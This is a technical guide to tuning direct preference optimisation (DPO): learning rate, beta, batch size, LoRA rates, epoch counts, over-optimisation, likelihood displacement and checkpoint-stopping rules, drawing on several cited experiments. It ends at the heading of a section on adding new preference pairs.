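The ratio of learning rate to batch size determines how far each pair can move the weights. Lowering the batch size from 64 to 16 raises the number of steps from 31 to 125. The gradients also become noisier, so the distance the weights actually move grows by less than a factor of four.

Alrashed studied the ratio of learning rate to batch size while adapting the Tülu 3 recipe to SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. One version used a DPO learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 12, a ratio about 17 times that of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The other used 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 32, about four times Tülu 3's ratio. Both trained for one epoch on the Tülu 3 preference data, with length-normalised DPO and β at 5. The model with the higher ratio scored much better on mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction-following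 (IFEval), but worse on science questions (ARC).

| Test | High ratio: SFT → DPO | Gain | Low ratio: SFT → DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.0 → 51.6 | 2.6 | 42.8 → 44.7 | 1.9 |
| IFEval | 61.0 → 67.7 | 6.7 | 47.8 → 56.6 | 8.8 |
| ARC | 51.0 → 51.5 | 0.5 | 55.6 → 57.1 | 1.5 |

Most of the difference was already there before DPO, because the two versions also had very different SFT settings, with ratios more than 100 times apart. During DPO, the low-ratio model gained more on two of these three tests. Alrashed swept the ratio systematically only for SFT, on a 135-million-parameter model. The results are a reason to include batch size in a sweep, but they don't establish that a high ratio is better for DPO.

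### Which way beta works

Published guides disagree on the effect of raising β, though the form of the loss determines which is right. Thinking Machines describes higher values as more conservative. Hugging Face's training playbook says the opposite, that lower values keep the model near the reference and higher ones let it match the preference data more closely.

Call the number of nats by which the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one since the start of training d, so that the reward margin m is βd. Suppose that raters compare the same two answers many times and prefer the chosen one in three comparisons out of four. The average loss is

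−0.75 · log σ(βd) − 0.25 · log σ(−βd)

and it is lowest where σ(βd) = 0.75. That gives βd = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, or d = 1.10/β. A higher β puts the optimum closer to the reference model.

If the raters always agree, there is no finite optimum, but β still sets how far the model moves before a pair has little further effect on training. The last column of the table gives the gain at which the margin reaches 4 and the pair's weight has fallen to 3.6% of its initial value.

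| β | d at the optimum, with 75% agreement | d at which a pair has 3.6% of its weight left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110 nats | 400 nats |
| 0.1 | 11 nats | 40 nats |
| 0.5 | 2.2 nats | 8 nats |

Thinking Machines is therefore right about the direction. The reversed account probably comes from a second effect of β. The loss gradient contains β as a factor, so a higher β also makes the gradient from every pair larger at the start of training.

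### Beta as a multiplier of the gradient

Kruzhilov set out to separate these two effects. In a pair's weight, β · σ(−βd), the β inside σ determines how large d must be before the weight fades, and the β in front scales the whole weight. At the start of training d is 0 and the weight is β/2, so a tenfold cut in β cuts the initial gradient tenfold.

The clearest tests used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient and so leaves the effect visible. Kruzhilov trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, for six epochs with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 24. Across a twentyfold range of β, the size of the first gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2%, as the formula predicts. The distance from the reference model rose and then fell as β increased:

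| β | KL divergence per token | Average d on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.042 | 16 nats |
| 0.001 | 0.353 | 28 nats |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.540 | 75 nats |
| 0.04 | 0.130 | 29 nats |
| 0.2 | 0.019 | 15 nats |

When β is at least 0.0025, raising it keeps the model closer to the reference, as the loss implies. Below that, the gradients are so weak that training ends before the model can move as far from the reference as the smaller β allows.

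Kruzhilov models this by assuming that a pair stops mattering once its gradient falls below some threshold τ. Setting β · σ(−βd) = τ and solving for d gives

d = (1/β) · ln(β/τ − 1)

If β is below 2τ, the gradient is under the threshold from the first step and the model should not move. The largest movement comes at a β of about 4.6τ. With τ at 0.0006, the formula reproduces the shape of the curve quite well, but Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same runs, so the fit is not an independent test. The formula also predicts no movement for β below about 0.0012, yet the run at 0.001 had a higher KL divergence than any run with β at 0.02 or above.

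A second experiment is more worrying because it shows that comparing runs by their loss can be misleading. Kruzhilov trained the same model on UltraFeedback twice, once with β at 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻³, and once with β at 0.02 and half that learning rate. The product of β and the learning rate was the same in both runs, and the loss on held-out pairs after six epochs was nearly the same, at 0.521 and 0.522. But the first model had moved almost three times as far from the reference, with a KL divergence of 0.81 per token against 0.28.

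The model that moved further also performed worse. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.6%, compared with 62.4% for the other model, and it scored about two points lower on IFEval. These are averages over four runs each.

This happens because the loss depends only on the product βd. A gain of 100 nats with β at 0.01 and a gain of 50 nats with β at 0.02 both give a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313. The contrast was even larger in single runs on HelpSteer3, where the losses were nearly equal but the KL divergence differed tenfold. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset, the losses matched less closely, but the distances still differed by a factor of two to three.

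Kruzhilov corrects for this by subtracting 0.693 from the loss and dividing the result by β. This rescaling leaves the optimum unchanged but removes the factor of β in front of the gradient, so the initial gradient is the same for every β. It also makes losses comparable across values of β. In the UltraFeedback comparison, which ran each of the two settings once, the final training losses looked the same before rescaling but were −17.5 and −9.0 after it.

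Rescaling doesn't produce a better model. With the learning rate adjusted to match, eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3 showed no significant difference on any benchmark. All of Kruzhilov's experiments used models of 2.7 to 4 billion parameters and trained only adapters.

### What remains of the effect under Adam

Adam cancels most of the second effect. If β multiplies every gradient by ten, the average gradient and the square root of the average squared gradient both grow tenfold, so their ratio stays the same. This fails only when the gradients are so small that ε is no longer negligible next to them.

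Kruzhilov used training logs to estimate how low β must be for the optimizer's ε to shrink the training steps. For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, ε halved the size of the first steps at a β of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ and cut it by a tenth at about 6 × 10⁻⁶. In runs with AdamW, models trained with β at 10⁻⁶ or less stayed close to the reference model, with the loss stuck near 0.693, while one trained with β at 0.001 clearly learned. Ordinary values of β, from about 0.01 to 0.2, are thousands of times too high for this to happen.

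If training has left the model unchanged, β is usually the wrong setting to adjust. Early in training all margins are close to zero, so every pair has about the same weight regardless of β, and Adam cancels the factor of β that scales all the gradients. Runs with β at 0.05 and 0.2 therefore make almost the same updates. β starts to affect which pairs still influence the model only when the margins approach 1, which with β at 0.1 means a relative gain of about 10 nats.

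Raising β can nevertheless lower the logged loss even when the model is unchanged. The gain of 1.96 nats gives a loss of 0.60 with β at 0.1 but 0.32 with β at 0.5. Reward accuracy and the reward difference divided by β would not change, so these are the figures to compare across values of β.

### The SmolLM3 sweeps

Hugging Face varied the learning rate and beta when training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or after extended reasoning. The training used APO-zero, a variant of the DPO loss that treats the chosen and rejected answers separately, so the exact best values may differ for ordinary DPO.

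The SFT learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the team tested preference-training rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵. Rates around ten times below the SFT rate improved the model in both modes, while higher rates damaged its extended reasoning. The best rate for direct answers was 5 × 10⁻⁶, but mostly because of a single coding benchmark, and the team settled on 10⁻⁶. It recommends scanning rates from 5 to 20 times below the SFT rate. In these experiments, the learning rate mattered more than the number of pairs.

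The β sweep ran from 0.01 to 0.99. A value of 0.1 gave the best results in both modes, and lower values made the model worse than it was before preference training. Without extended reasoning, performance was stable across several values.

Hugging Face concluded that matching the preference data was more useful than staying close to the reference. With the direction of β corrected, the same results support the opposite conclusion, because the low values that did the damage let the model move furthest from the reference. The playbook's warning that high values may erase abilities the benchmarks don't cover should likewise apply to low values instead. Its suggested range of 0.01 to 0.5 is still reasonable to explore, as long as the developer expects problems at the low end.

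### Length-normalised DPO uses a different scale

In their first experiments, on preference pairs from weak models, Geng and colleagues tried learning rates between 10⁻⁷ and 7 × 10⁻⁷ and β values of 5 and 10. Those β values look extremely cautious next to SmolLM3's 0.1.

They are in fact looser, because length normalisation in effect divides β by the number of tokens in the answer. For two answers of 300 tokens, a β of 5 acts like 5/300 ≈ 0.017 in ordinary DPO, and a β of 10 like 0.033. The conversion depends on length, so a β of 5 corresponds to 0.1 with 50-token answers and to 0.0017 with 3,000-token reasoning answers. If the two answers in a pair differ in length, no single value of β in ordinary DPO is equivalent.

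Using a value from one version in the other causes confusing failures:

- **β of 5 in ordinary DPO.** A pair reaches a margin of 4 after a relative gain of only 0.8 nats. The loss falls to 0.018 and the log looks excellent, but the model has barely changed.
- **β of 0.1 in length-normalised DPO.** If the chosen answer gains half a nat per token on the rejected one, the margin is only 0.05 and the loss 0.668. The log suggests that nothing has happened, although over 300 tokens the model has moved by 150 nats.

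Adam cancels the difference in gradient size, so neither version needs a different learning rate because of its β. Geng and colleagues chose their low rates by searching near the defaults of earlier work, including Tülu 3.

### Learning rates for adapters

LoRA is the main exception to the rates above. Hugging Face's documentation recommends a rate about ten times higher for adapters, and a rough calculation shows why. LoRA changes a weight matrix by (α/r) · B · A, where A and B are small matrices, r is their rank and α is a scaling constant. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first.

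Take a layer 4,096 units wide, with Kruzhilov's settings of r = 16 and α = 32. Under a common initialisation, the entries of A have a typical size of about 0.009. Adam's first step moves each entry of B by about the learning rate. Each entry of the full matrix then changes by a sum of 16 small terms with mixed signs, multiplied by α/r = 2:

2 × √16 × 0.009 × learning rate ≈ 0.07 × learning rate

In full training, the same entry would move by the whole learning rate, about 14 times as far. The ratio changes as B grows and depends on the rank, α and the layer's width, so the tenfold rule is only a starting point.

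A low learning rate can work for an adapter if the run is long enough. In Kruzhilov's AdamW experiment on UltraFeedback, the run with β at 0.001 clearly learned at a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but it made six passes over 61,054 pairs in batches of 16, or about 22,900 steps. A 31-step run at the same rate would likely leave the model unchanged.

Direct comparisons of adapters with full training are harder to interpret. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing. After SFT and DPO, accuracy was 90.05% with full training and 88.48% with LoRA adapters. DPO added 0.18 percentage points with full training and 0.78 with LoRA.

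The gap between LoRA and full training may partly reflect the learning rates. In SFT, the adapters trained at only four times the rate of full training, and Feng and Yang list no other rate for them. An adapter of rank 16 also did worse than one of rank 8, which they attribute to too few updates for the extra parameters. In DPO, the adapters used 5 × 10⁻⁶, a rate chosen in a sweep that used full training. They ran each setting once, on a task where every answer is one of two labels. An adapter therefore needs its own learning-rate sweep before a weak result can be attributed to LoRA.

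The same experiments included small DPO sweeps with full training. The lowest learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, did slightly better than 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, and accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points as β went from 0.1 to 0.5. Feng and Yang describe β as the strength of the preference signal. The loss they print has no reference model, so β in that loss cannot control how far the trained model moves from one.

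### A sweep for a small dataset

The following learning rate sweep suits about 2,000 pairs and a model of a few billion parameters. It uses ordinary DPO with AdamW, β at 0.1, a batch size of 16 and one epoch, which gives 125 steps, with warm-up over the first 10%. Each rate is about three times the previous one, because smaller increments are hard to tell apart in a noisy test.

| Peak rate, full training | Peak rate, LoRA | Budget in full training, compared with Tülu 3 8B |
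|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6% |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 18% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 59% |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 177% |

The highest learning rate tested should be high enough that training fails. If it doesn't fail, the developer should add a higher rate. All runs should use the same pairs in the same order, so that only the rate differs.

After each run, the developer records four things:

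1. the relative gain d on held-out pairs, which is the reward difference divided by β;
2. the change in the chosen answers' log-probability;
3. the KL divergence from the reference model, measured on newly sampled answers;
4. the rate of the intended behaviour on a few hundred prompts, along with scores on a few unrelated tasks.

The best learning rate is the lowest one that clearly produces the behaviour without lowering the unrelated scores. Repeating the run with a different random seed helps check that the result wasn't luck. If d grows steadily with the learning rate but the behaviour doesn't change even at the highest rate, the steps were large enough and the problem is in the pairs or the test.

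β is worth varying only after that, and only if d has reached about 10 nats. Below that, β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 will give similar models. Above it, a higher β can restrain a model that has learned the behaviour but drifted too far. If the gradients from the pairs shrank too early, a lower β lets the model keep learning from them.

A learning rate that is too high usually causes several problems at once. The training loss jumps instead of falling, sometimes above 0.693, and the gradient norm spikes. An average loss above 0.693 on held-out pairs means the model does worse than before training, typically because it has become very confident about pairs it ranks wrongly. The log-probability of the chosen answers may drop by tens of nats while the margin keeps widening. Two runs with different seeds may produce noticeably different models.

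Sampled answers often show the problem sooner than averages. The developer should look for repeated phrases, sudden changes in length and answers that don't address the prompt. Long, difficult tasks should be tested separately, since some learning rates worsened SmolLM3's extended reasoning without harming its direct answers. KL divergence can serve as a rough warning. In Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback comparison, the model at 0.28 nats per token was much better than the one at 0.81, though the safe limit will differ between models and datasets.

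When these signs appear, the developer should lower the learning rate first. Under Adam, raising β does little to shrink the early steps, which may already have damaged the model.

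## Running more epochs and knowing when to stop

If a learning-rate sweep moves the behaviour in the right direction but not far enough, the easiest next step is often to train for more epochs on the same pairs. Each epoch adds optimiser steps, so three epochs have three times the learning-rate budget of one at the same peak rate.

Repeating the data can't add evidence about the preference. If 200 of 2,000 labels are wrong, the second epoch repeats those 200 errors and gives them a larger share of the weight. Suppose the model has learned the general preference in the first epoch, with a reward margin of 2 on every correctly labelled pair and −2 on every wrongly labelled one. A correct pair then has 24% of its initial weight and a wrong one 176%. The wrong labels make up a tenth of the data but 45% of the total weight, so much of the second epoch trains the model to fit labelling errors.

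The learning-rate schedule complicates comparisons between epochs. If the rate falls linearly to zero over three epochs, the first epoch accounts for 56% of the learning rate summed over all steps, the second 33% and the third 11%. A small gain in the third epoch may therefore be due to small steps rather than exhausted data. A checkpoint saved after the first epoch of such a run also differs from a finished one-epoch run with the same peak rate, because its summed learning rate is about two-thirds larger.

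### What further epochs have bought

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) report the clearest gains from repetition in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to avoid a topic when its instructions forbid it, using a dataset of 162,000 synthetic conversations. The rejected reply mentioned the forbidden topic, and the chosen reply was a 70-billion-parameter model's revision that steered the conversation elsewhere.

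| Epochs of DPO | Success on validation conversations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% |
| 1 | 80.2% |
| 2 | 81.2% |
| 3 | 82.8% |

The first epoch brought 85% of the total gain. The validation set held about 2% of the data, or roughly 3,200 conversations, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The one-point gain in the second epoch could be chance, but the 2.6-point gain over both extra epochs probably is not. Castricato and colleagues suspected that their high β of 0.5 limited the later gains. They kept one epoch for their final models to preserve general ability. They report general benchmarks only for those models, so the side effects of the second and third epochs are unknown.

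One epoch in that experiment took about 2,400 steps. A developer with 2,000 pairs and a batch size of 16 would need about 19 epochs to train for that many steps, so a plateau after one pass over a large dataset doesn't imply a plateau after one pass over a small one.

The best stopping point came earlier in a second experiment, reported in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a study of the abilities that models lose during preference training. The researchers ran DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model for up to three epochs and evaluated it every half epoch. On held-out pairs, loss was lowest and accuracy highest after one epoch. But the validation reward was slightly higher after half an epoch, so stopping at the lowest held-out loss was a little late.

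Other runs improved for longer before they got worse. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on UltraFeedback with β at 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. After each epoch, a 70-billion-parameter judge compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The DPO model's win rate rose over the first few epochs and then dropped markedly for every starting model they tried.

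The smallest experiment suggests that adding more rejected answers for the same prompts can amount to repetition. Feng and Yang also trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original text as the chosen answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. They measured character overlap with the original on a scale of 0 to 100. DPO raised the score by 0.19 with 97 pairs and by 0.28 with 65. When they used five rejected attempts for each of the 65 prompts, for a total of 325 pairs, the best checkpoint was the one from before DPO.

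The 325 pairs contained only 65 chosen answers, so the model trained on each one 40 times in eight epochs. Feng and Yang blame the failure on repeating so few answers. The evidence is weak, because the development set had only 12 poems and a single model's scores varied by about 0.28 between random seeds. Even the two gains may be noise. Still, a developer should count distinct prompts as well as pairs before deciding how many epochs to run.

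Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often tolerates more repetition. On the paraphrase task, Feng and Yang found that SFT accuracy peaked after the ninth of ten epochs. In the same experiments, a larger dataset worked better than repeating a smaller one. Two epochs on 283,000 examples gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 86.2, while 20 epochs on 28,300 examples gave about 82.9. Both runs took the same number of steps and showed the model about 566,000 examples, counting repeats. Going from 10 epochs to 20 on the smaller dataset added only about half a point.

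Long training is riskier with DPO than with SFT. An overfitted SFT model has at least learned to reproduce answers that someone judged good, whereas DPO also pushes the model away from the rejected answers.

### A loss that always rewards a larger margin

The DPO loss has a finite optimum only for pairs on which raters disagree. Most preference datasets contain each pair once, with one label, and the loss for such a pair is −log σ(βd), where d is the relative gain of the chosen answer. This loss keeps falling as d rises, however large d already is.

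A log-probability can't exceed zero, so a chosen answer that starts at −120 can gain at most 120 nats. For d to grow without limit, the rejected answer's log-probability has to go to minus infinity, so its probability goes to zero. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 changes how quickly the loss approaches zero but not the end point. β is meant to control the penalty for moving away from the reference model, but that penalty has no effect on the optimum.

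Azar, Rowland and colleagues raised this objection to DPO in 2023. It applies to one epoch as well as to several, but one epoch usually ends far from the optimum. During the first epoch, the model can lower its loss on new pairs only by learning features that many pairs share. When the pairs are repeated, it can also learn details specific to each pair, so conflicting labels on similar pairs no longer offset each other.

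Under plain gradient descent, the margin on a pair grows more slowly as training continues. Once the margin is large, it grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the steps adds about 0.7 to it, or 7 nats before scaling by a β of 0.1. Adam weakens this slowdown because its steps stay almost as large when all the gradients shrink together. The remaining limits on the margin's growth are the learning-rate schedule and the length of the run.

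The alternative that Azar and colleagues proposed, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write it as

IPO loss = (m − 1)², where m = βd

The minimum is at m = 1, so the model should stop when d reaches 1/β. That is 10 nats with β at 0.1 and 2 nats with β at 0.5, so β again determines how far the model moves. They also test a third loss, SLiC, which is max(0, 1 − m). It stops pushing at the same point but does not pull the model back if d goes past it. The table compares the three losses with β at 0.1.

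| Relative gain d | Margin m | DPO loss | SLiC loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.018 | 0 | 9 |

IPO sets a target only for the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability. If the target is 10 nats, the loss is zero even when the chosen answer loses 100 nats and the rejected one loses 110.

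### Quality rises with divergence and then falls

Rafailov and colleagues tested all three losses on summarising Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch at seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. With each loss, the win rate rose as the model moved away from the reference model, then peaked and fell. This is over-optimisation, in which the training objective keeps improving while real quality declines.

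Most runs with the loosest constraint peaked a quarter of the way through the epoch. No pair had appeared twice by then, so the decline does not require repetition. Distance from the reference model is a better guide to when to stop than the number of epochs, though the best distance depends on the model. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest for a given β and got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to decline.

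IPO helped in these experiments. At the same β, it ended closer to the reference than the other two losses, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation. Scale may explain part of this, because DPO keeps increasing the margin beyond 1 and IPO does not. A DPO run with a higher β would also have stayed closer to the reference. IPO is a reasonable choice for developers who want to train for several epochs, but these runs lasted only one, so they don't show how it behaves over repeated passes through the data.

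To describe the rise and fall, Rafailov and colleagues used a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to reinforcement learning:

gain = s · (a − b · ln s), where s = √KL

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks where the derivative is zero, at ln s = a/b − 1. By this formula, the model has 85% of the maximum gain at a quarter of the best KL divergence and 61% at four times the best divergence. At about 7.4 times, the gain is zero. Stopping too early therefore loses less of the gain than overshooting by the same factor. A quadratic curve in s fitted about equally well, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

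The decline did not show up in the training log. For DPO and SLiC, neither loss nor reward accuracy correlated much with win rate. For IPO, accuracy correlated weakly with win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. The correlation disappeared among models of the same size.

### How much divergence a dataset can support

A model trained on more comparisons should be able to move further from its starting point before its quality declines, and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calculates how much further. The paper assumes that the true quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation S. The best of n randomly drawn answers is then about S · √(2 ln n) above average, and a model that always picks it has a KL divergence of at most ln n from one that picks at random.

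A limited dataset adds a second constraint. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the model has no information about the quality of any others. If a fraction p of the answers is relevant to a given prompt, then

gain ≤ S · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence. Up to about ln(pM), a larger divergence can buy more quality. Beyond that, the data can't guide any further selection.

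The divergence that the data supports grows logarithmically, so ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 nats more. Going from 2,000 comparisons to 20,000 raises the possible gain by about 13% if all answers are relevant to every prompt, and by about 27% if 1% are. Repeating the data leaves M unchanged, so extra epochs can increase the divergence but not the amount that the data supports.

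Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, used them to select among up to 8,192 answers, and measured the best true reward. For the smallest model, a curve in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

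These experiments used separate reward models, and none trained a language model with DPO. For DPO, ln M is far too small to serve as a stopping point. Kruzhilov's better UltraFeedback model had a divergence of 0.28 nats per token, or 84 nats over a 300-token answer, while ln M for its roughly 61,000 pairs is 11. DPO also changes wording and style in ways unrelated to selecting better answers, and those changes add to the KL divergence. The theory supports letting a model trained on more data move further from the reference model, but how far has to be determined by testing.

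### Where the lost probability goes

Long DPO runs often lower the probability of the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones, an effect known as likelihood displacement. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, illustrate why the loss allows it with a chosen answer that starts at a probability of 0.4 and a rejected one at 0.1. All other answers share the remaining 0.5. Two possible outcomes of training show the problem:

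| | Chosen | Rejected | All others | Relative gain d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chosen answer rises | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.81 nats |
| Both answers fall | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.799 | 3.91 nats |

The second outcome has the lower loss, even though the chosen answer is half as likely as before and most of the model's output is now text that was never part of a comparison. The chosen answer's log-probability could rise by at most 0.92 nats, while the rejected answer's can fall without limit.

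For long answers this ceiling matters less, since an answer at −118 has plenty of room to rise. There the cause lies in the weights that the two answers share. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. A small step of plain gradient descent changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

chosen: |g_c|² − g_c · g_r

rejected: g_c · g_r − |g_r|²

If the answers have nothing in common, g_c · g_r is zero, so the chosen answer rises and the rejected one falls. If the answers are similar, their gradients point in nearly the same direction. With a cosine of 0.8, g_c at length 1 and g_r at length 2, the chosen answer changes by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the rejected one by 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. Both fall, but the difference between them still grows by 1.8.

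The effect can appear late because g_r tends to grow as training suppresses the rejected answers. The gradient for a token tends to be larger when the model gives that token a lower probability. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) observed the effect in a small network that chose among ten answers to each of four prompts. The chosen answers first gained probability and then lost it, while answers absent from the training data gained probability.

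Yan and colleagues say the chosen answer's probability falls because the gradient with respect to the rejected answer's probability becomes much larger than the one for the chosen answer. But the gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite. The imbalance could lower the chosen answer's probability only through shared weights, which they also mention.

The preference pairs don't determine which other answers gain probability. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and two contradictory labels, where one label ranks the first answer above the second and the other reverses them. If the reference model gives those two answers equal probability, a model that splits its probability evenly between them has the lowest possible loss, but so does a model that puts nearly all its probability on the third answer, which neither label includes.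 In a slightly larger experiment with a single preference, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, so a finite target for the margin does not prevent displacement.

Repeating the data is much safer when the preferred and rejected answers are the only ones possible. In the paraphrase experiments, the model could give only two labels, so any probability taken from the wrong one went to the right one. Feng and Yang found the best DPO checkpoint after the fifth of six epochs in one run, the seventh of ten in another and the ninth of ten in a third.

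Some fall in the chosen answers' probability is unavoidable if SFT has already taught the reference model to write answers like them. Their average change in log-probability is then approximately minus the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference, measured on the reference model's own answers. A divergence can't be negative, so the average falls as soon as the model changes. Rafailov and colleagues found that as the chosen answers lost probability, the win rate first rose and later fell. A moderate decline in probability is no reason to stop a run, but a decline that continues after the behaviour has levelled off is a reason to stop.

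### What the remedies can do

Stopping early on the held-out DPO loss is simple but unreliable. In the experiments by Barla and colleagues, the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss was not the best one, and checkpoints with a higher loss tended to win more comparisons. The loss can rise without any change in ranking. Suppose the model has a margin of 1 on 70% of held-out pairs and −1 on the rest, which gives an average loss of 0.613. If further training doubles every margin, the loss rises to 0.727, although the model still ranks the same 70% correctly. We can't tell from the loss whether the model's answers have become better or worse.

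Early stopping seems feasible from the times Barla and colleagues report, although they rule it out on the grounds that nobody can monitor the quality of generated answers during training. An epoch with their 8-billion-parameter model took 3.6 hours, and generating and judging 805 answers took about half an hour on one GPU. With a smaller test, a developer could check quality several times per run.

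Another remedy adds an SFT term for the chosen answer to the loss:

loss = −log σ(m) − α · log π(c | x)

This directly opposes the fall in the chosen answer's probability, but its strength α is hard to set. Cho and colleagues point out that the total weight on raising the chosen answer is β · σ(−m) + α. With β at 0.1, the first term is never more than 0.1, so an α of 1 outweighs it at least tenfold. The first term also shrinks as the margin m grows, while α stays constant, so a long run gradually turns into SFT. In their two-answer example, α values of 0.01 and 0.1 were too weak to make much difference, 1 worked well, and 10 pulled the model far from the reference.

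Those values apply to the log-probability of the whole answer. If a program averages the added term over tokens, an α of 1 on a 300-token answer acts like 0.003.

The larger objection to adding an SFT term is that in many synthetic pairs, the chosen answer is better than the rejected one but no better than what the model already writes. Imitating such answers can make the model worse, as the Allen Institute found when it further trained its Olmo model with SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers. Adding the term makes sense when the developer would be happy for the model to write exactly the chosen answers.

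Two variants try to protect the chosen answer in other ways. DPO-Positive adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. Cho and colleagues argue that its loss can still be minimized by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero while barely raising the chosen answer's. Their Bounded-DPO replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities. With an equal mixture, suppressing the rejected answer can contribute at most 0.69 nats to d. The rest has to come from raising the chosen answer's probability, so on long answers the method is close to imitation and shares its drawback.

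Barla and colleagues address the problem with PEPO, a pessimistic ensemble method that splits the pairs into two or more separate parts and trains one adapter on each. During generation, the model gives each token the lowest probability any adapter assigns it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If an answer became likely by accident in one adapter, the others suppress it. With two adapters for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for the 8-billion-parameter one, the win rate rose and then stayed stable over further epochs.

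| Share of wins against the starting model, at each method's best epoch | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| χ²PO, a variant with a stronger penalty for leaving the reference | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| DPO with an added SFT term | 69.7% | 72.4% |

The SFT term in this comparison covered rejected answers as well as chosen ones, so the last row does not test the usual method.

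PEPO has drawbacks for a small project. Each adapter learns from only part of the data, and performance fell when Barla and colleagues split the data too finely. Splitting 2,000 pairs among three adapters leaves about 667 for each. The adapters also have to run together, so the resulting set can't serve as the starting point for further training. Nor can PEPO correct a fault present throughout the dataset. If every synthetic rejected answer has the same accidental mark, all the adapters learn it and agree.

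A simpler way to undo some over-training is to average the model's weights from before and after training. Lin and colleagues found that this balanced reward and retained abilities better than nearly all the alternatives they tried, including early stopping. Their main comparison used repeated fine-tuning on the model's best answers, not DPO. With LoRA, averaging only requires multiplying the adapter's contribution by a number between 0 and 1, so a developer can test several values without retraining.

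### A stopping rule

Neither the epoch count nor the held-out loss reliably identifies the best checkpoint, so the choice should be based on what the model writes for prompts outside the training data. The following procedure suits a dataset of about 2,000 pairs.

1. Before training, set aside two groups of about 300 prompts each. One should call for the intended behaviour, and the other should represent ordinary use.
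2. Plan for three epochs and save a checkpoint at each quarter of the first epoch and every half epoch after that, which gives eight in total.
3. At each checkpoint, generate answers to both groups. Record the rate of the behaviour on the first group and, on the second, how often a judge prefers the new answer to the starting model's. The judge should see the two answers in random order.
4. Stop if the behaviour has not reached a new high for two checkpoints in a row, or if the judge prefers the starting model's answers by more than chance would explain.
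5. Among the checkpoints without such a loss of quality, keep the earliest one whose behaviour rate is within one standard error of the best.

Choosing the earliest adequate checkpoint makes sense because, on the over-optimisation curve, stopping slightly early does less harm than stopping late. It also makes the developer less likely to pick a checkpoint that scored well by luck. With 300 prompts and a behaviour rate of 25%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. If eight checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about 3.6 points better than it is. The developer should therefore measure the final model once more on new prompts.

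The training log can still show why a run has stalled. If reward accuracy keeps rising on the training pairs but not on held-out ones, further epochs are unlikely to help. If the relative gain d is below about 10 nats and both held-out accuracy and the behaviour are still rising at the last checkpoint, the run was probably too short. The developer should then start again with a longer schedule, because the learning rate is almost zero by the end of the old one.

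## Adding more preference pairs

Adding new preference pairs gives the model more training steps and new evidence about the preference, while repeating the existing pairs only adds steps. New pairs help most when the existing ones are too few or too narrow, and much less when the old and new pairs all share the same fault.

### What new pairs can correct

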